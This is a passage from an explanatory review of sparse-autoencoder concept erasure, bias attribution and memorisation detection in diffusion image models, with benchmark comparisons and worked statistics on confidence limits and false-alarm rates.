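| SAeUron, as published | 78.8 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 90.0 |
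| SAeUron, rerun by Cassano and colleagues | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 | 82.3 |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 91.5 |
| SalUn | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 94.3 |

Cassano and colleagues report that SAEmnesia scores 9.2 points higher than SAeUron, based on their own rerun of SAeUron's released code. Against SAeUron's published scores, the improvement is only 1.5 points. SalUn beats both methods on objects, though SAEmnesia has the highest average when styles are included.

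In the first column, a ruined image also counts as a successful removal. If the prompt is for a dog, for example, the classifier doesn't recognise one in the ruined image.

Removing several objects at once does more damage to the model's other concepts. After Cassano and colleagues removed nine objects, the classifiers failed to recognise the removed objects in 92.4% of cases, but the recognition score for everything else fell to 60.9%. With SAeUron, these figures were 64% and 48.4%. Removing many styles did much less damage. When Cywiński and Deja removed 49 of the 50 styles together, the classifiers still recognised the remaining style in about 97% of cases and the objects in 95%.

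In a more practical test, Cywiński and Deja used I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. The detector NudeNet found 743 exposed body parts in Stable Diffusion 1.4's images before the removal and 18 after it. Ordinary images matched their prompts almost as well as before. Cassano and colleagues got 47 detections by changing one feature and 9 by changing two. The two-feature edit used a strength of −600, and SAeUron needed 205 features to reach 18, so neither result comes from a small edit to a few interpretable features. The difference between 9 and 18 could be partly chance.

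### One flagged image in 142

*SharedSAE*, which uses a single dictionary for four blocks and all the denoising steps of Stable Diffusion XL, has the lowest count of flagged images. Lei and Yao subtracted the top ten nudity features in each block while generating images for 142 of the I2P prompts. NudeNet flagged 59 images without the subtraction and 1 with it, which showed a bare foot. The best of the five other methods they compared left 16 flagged images.

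One flagged image in 142 is a rate of 0.7%, but the 95% confidence interval extends to about 3.9%. If the true rate were 3.9%, there would still be a 2.5% chance of seeing at most one flagged image. Over a million similar prompts, a rate of 0.7% would produce about 7,000 flagged images, and 3.9% would produce about 39,000. In a second test, Lei and Yao took 139 images that NudeNet had flagged, and again only one remained flagged after the change, which gives about the same upper limit.

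This limit holds only for prompts like those in the test and for a detector that makes no mistakes. The detector also counts things few people would call nudity. The most common detections in the original images were bellies (34) and armpits (23), so the 59 flagged images include many harmless ones. SharedSAE's count isn't directly comparable to the 743 and 18 above, which are numbers of body parts instead of images and come from a different model. The main results don't include a score for how much the change affects unrelated pictures.

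### Side effects of shared features

Removing the features for one concept can damage another. When Cywiński and Deja removed the features for dogs, the pictures of cats got worse, and removing those for cats also harmed the pictures of dogs. They traced this to feature 17704, which responds to the heads of both animals. The method chose it for both during the first 10 of 100 denoising steps, when σ falls from about 15 to about 8 on the model's standard schedule. In later steps, the features chosen for one animal hardly responded to the other.

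The score in step 2 does little to prevent this. Suppose a feature makes up 2% of the activation on both cats and dogs and is inactive for the other 18 objects. Its average share over the 19 objects other than cats is 2%/19, or about 0.1%, so its score for cats is 0.019, almost the same as the 0.020 of a feature that responds only to cats. Comparing cats only with their closest neighbours would give the shared feature a score of 0.

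A better score wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the network is probably right to share features between related concepts in the early steps. At high noise, the best estimates of a cat's head and a dog's head are nearly the same blur, so the network gains little from representing them separately. Removing a concept in the early steps will therefore tend to damage related concepts. By the time the concepts have separate features, the outline is already there. For their example pictures, Cassano and colleagues applied their method only in the final 25 steps, to reduce artefacts.

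SAEmnesia trains one feature per concept, but in the version its developers recommend, cats and dogs still share their most active feature at 10 denoising steps, the same number as in SAeUron. Three other versions had no overlap, but their average scores on objects were between 69% and 86%, compared with 91.5% for the recommended version. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) proposes SAEParate, which instead trains the whole pattern of active features to differ between concepts.

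SharedSAE has a similar feature, number 6223, which is among the top ten features for cats, dogs and horses in the middle block. It activates on the animal's body regardless of species or pose, and it is 10 to 100 times less active for other concepts. Suppressing it to remove horses would also affect cats and dogs.

Feature sharing may also explain why a person can appear in the outline of an erased motorcycle, since the features that set the outline are probably not specific to motorcycles. If the edit suppresses only the features that identify the motorcycle, the network must still fill the space. In another example, erasing a green truck removed the truck but left its colour in the background.

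Styles were the hardest concepts for SharedSAE to remove, although they were the easiest for SAeUron. Using 50 features per block instead of 10 weakened the five styles Lei and Yao tried but did not remove them. A style such as cyberpunk consists of neon colours, reflections and lighting all over the picture, so many of its features are active in most locations. The search's rule against very common features therefore discards some of the features needed to remove the style. When Lei and Yao erased styles from the same prompts they had used to find the features, the styles mostly disappeared, so the search may not carry over well to new prompts. SAeUron had an easier task, because its model had been fine-tuned on exactly the 50 styles in the test.

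Erasure can also fail after a successful test, because it may hide a capability that other prompts or further training can bring back.

### Social bias

Explaining a bias is harder to test than removing a concept, because the researcher has to show that a particular feature caused it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for features behind gender, age and race in two diffusion models. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations and a small classifier that estimates from the features s the probability F(s) that the image shows, for example, a woman. They then divided this probability among the features:

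Aᵢ = (sᵢ − s′ᵢ) · (average of ∂F/∂sᵢ on the straight path from s′ to s)

where s′ is a baseline, such as all features at 0. Suppose F is the product of two features with values 1 and 0.5, so F = 0.5. Along the path from (0, 0), the average slope is 0.25 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second. Multiplying each slope by its feature's value gives 0.25 for both, and the two shares add up to the 0.5 that they explain.

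Shi and colleagues summed these shares over a set of generated images, kept the highest-ranked features, and changed them during generation by multiplying them or adding a constant. Changing the features during generation is essential because the shares explain the classifier's answer, and the denoiser may not use the same features. Shi and colleagues report that the changes controlled the level of bias while preserving image quality.

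They also found that different gender features control different characteristics, such as hairstyle. This complicates the measurement, because if an edit gives more people long hair and a classifier treats long hair as a sign of a woman, the model will look more balanced than it is.

*BiasMap* (2025) looks for bias in attention maps, which show the image regions that each word affects. In Stable Diffusion, the map for a profession such as "nurse" overlapped substantially with the maps for gender words, even when the prompt didn't mention gender. *BiasMap* presents this as a bias that an audit of finished images would miss. But "nurse" and "woman" both describe a person, so their maps should both cover the person in the picture. The overlap is informative only if it is clearly larger than the overlap between "nurse" and "man".

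A much simpler alternative to both methods is to generate 1,000 pictures of nurses and count how many show women. The result will be accurate to within about 3 percentage points, apart from counting errors. Internal features are worth the extra effort if they explain the imbalance or predict it for prompts that nobody has tried.

### Copied training images

Some prompts make a model reproduce a training photograph almost exactly. *Finding NeMo* (2024) traces this to individual neurons, meaning single channels in the network. For 28 memorised prompts, one neuron accounted for the copying. Switching off the neurons it identified produced more varied images, while switching off random neurons had no noticeable effect. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) examined 500 memorised prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found very similar sets of neurons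 using different groups of prompts. Deleting those neurons reduced the copying.

*Finding DoRI* (2025) disputes that memorised images are stored in particular places in the model. Many different text vectors, spread widely across the space of possible prompts, could trigger the same image, and they produced different activations. Methods for locating the responsible weights identified inconsistent sets for the same image, and deleting weights did not remove the images without reducing overall image quality.

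The findings are compatible if many different weights are each necessary for the copy. For example, a network might have 10,000 neurons, 50 of which would each spoil a particular copy if switched off. One method might find neuron 12 and another neuron 31, and both would pass the test. A random neuron would be one of the 50 only 0.5% of the time, so both results would also look convincing when compared with random neurons. A neuron whose removal stops the copying for one prompt therefore needn't be where the model stores the photograph.

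In *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the parts of a generated image copied from the training data attend much more strongly to the last token of the prompt than other parts do. This helps detect copying confined to one region of an image, which earlier detectors handled poorly.

*Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) finds memorised regions by looking for pixels whose possible values narrow to almost a single one. Some pixels have a narrow range for ordinary reasons, as in a plain white background, so the method subtracts the same measurement taken on a less-trained model or on one that receives no prompt, and attributes what remains to memorisation.

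### How often an alarm is right

Copies and other unwanted outputs are usually rare, so even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 95% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, and that 1 output in 1,000 is a true case. Among 100,000 outputs:

- 100 are true cases, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are harmless, and the detector flags 999 of them.

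Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be right.

Researchers often report accuracy on balanced data, which hides how many false positives a classifier produces when what it detects is rare. He and colleagues' smile classifier, which used 16 features, was 99.3% accurate on data where half of the photographs showed a smile. If only 1 photograph in 1,000 showed a smile, and the classifier made errors equally often on photographs with and without smiles, about 12% of the photographs it labeled as smiling would show a smile.

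A second check on the flagged outputs helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would keep about 90 of the 95 true cases and 10 of the 999 false alarms, so 90% of the final alarms would be correct. Two detectors that use the same network's activations may well make the same mistakes, and then the second adds little. A person or a separate image classifier would be a better second check.

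### Checking before an image exists

A check at an early step could stop a run before there is a picture to inspect. Stopping after 10 of 50 steps would also save 80% of the computation. The check's usefulness depends on what the early features contain, and the evidence so far suggests they contain more about broad layout than identity. Cywiński and Deja tested this using features from the run with an empty prompt, to exclude the influence of the words. A simple classifier recognised objects better as denoising went on, and styles became recognisable later than objects.

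Features from the run with the prompt will predict better at the first step, but a text classifier could often make the same prediction without running the denoiser. An early check on activations is useful only if it beats a classifier that reads the prompt, for instance by catching an innocent prompt that will produce a nude image from a particular starting noise. No early check can predict outcomes that depend on noise added later.

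Memorised images may be the best case for an early check. If a prompt leads to only one picture, the ideal denoiser outputs that picture instead of a blurred average, even at the highest noise level. The estimates with and without the prompt should differ much more than usual. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites earlier work that links memorisation to abnormally large predictions of this kind. This difference is available from the first step, while the attention pattern that Chen and colleagues found appears at the last one. However, if the model has copied only a small region, the rest of the picture dilutes the difference.

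### Tests on new prompts and new models

A detector or an erasure method needs to be tested on content that wasn't used to build it. Cywiński and Deja trained SAeUron's dictionary on 25 of the 50 styles and then removed all 50. Removal worked 99.8% of the time for styles in the training set but only 51% for the others. SAEmnesia did slightly better on unseen styles, at 53%. SAeUron's features describe things like ears and whiskers, and it also had trouble with content that has no such visible parts, such as harassment. On the full I2P benchmark, which includes hate, harassment and violence, it did only about as well as an older method that left 45% of the images inappropriate, while another method left 28%.

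Transferring the method to another model is harder still. When Cassano and colleagues tried it on SDXL Turbo, the classifiers failed to recognise the removed object 63.6% of the time but recognised the other objects only 45.2% of the time. The average, 54.4%, is barely better than the 50% an unmodified model would score, since it removes nothing and keeps everything. Cassano and colleagues warn that these figures are unreliable because the classifiers were trained on images from a different model.

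Auditors should set the features, editing strength and alarm threshold before running such a test, and should include concepts similar to the target, such as dogs in a test for cats. The test also needs several random seeds per prompt, because SharedSAE's leading features change with the seed.

The number of cases determines how strong a claim the test can support. By the standard applied to SharedSAE's result, showing that erasure fails on fewer than 1% of prompts takes about 370 prompts without a failure. Showing that an alarm's false-positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,700 harmless outputs without a false alarm. An auditor would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed.
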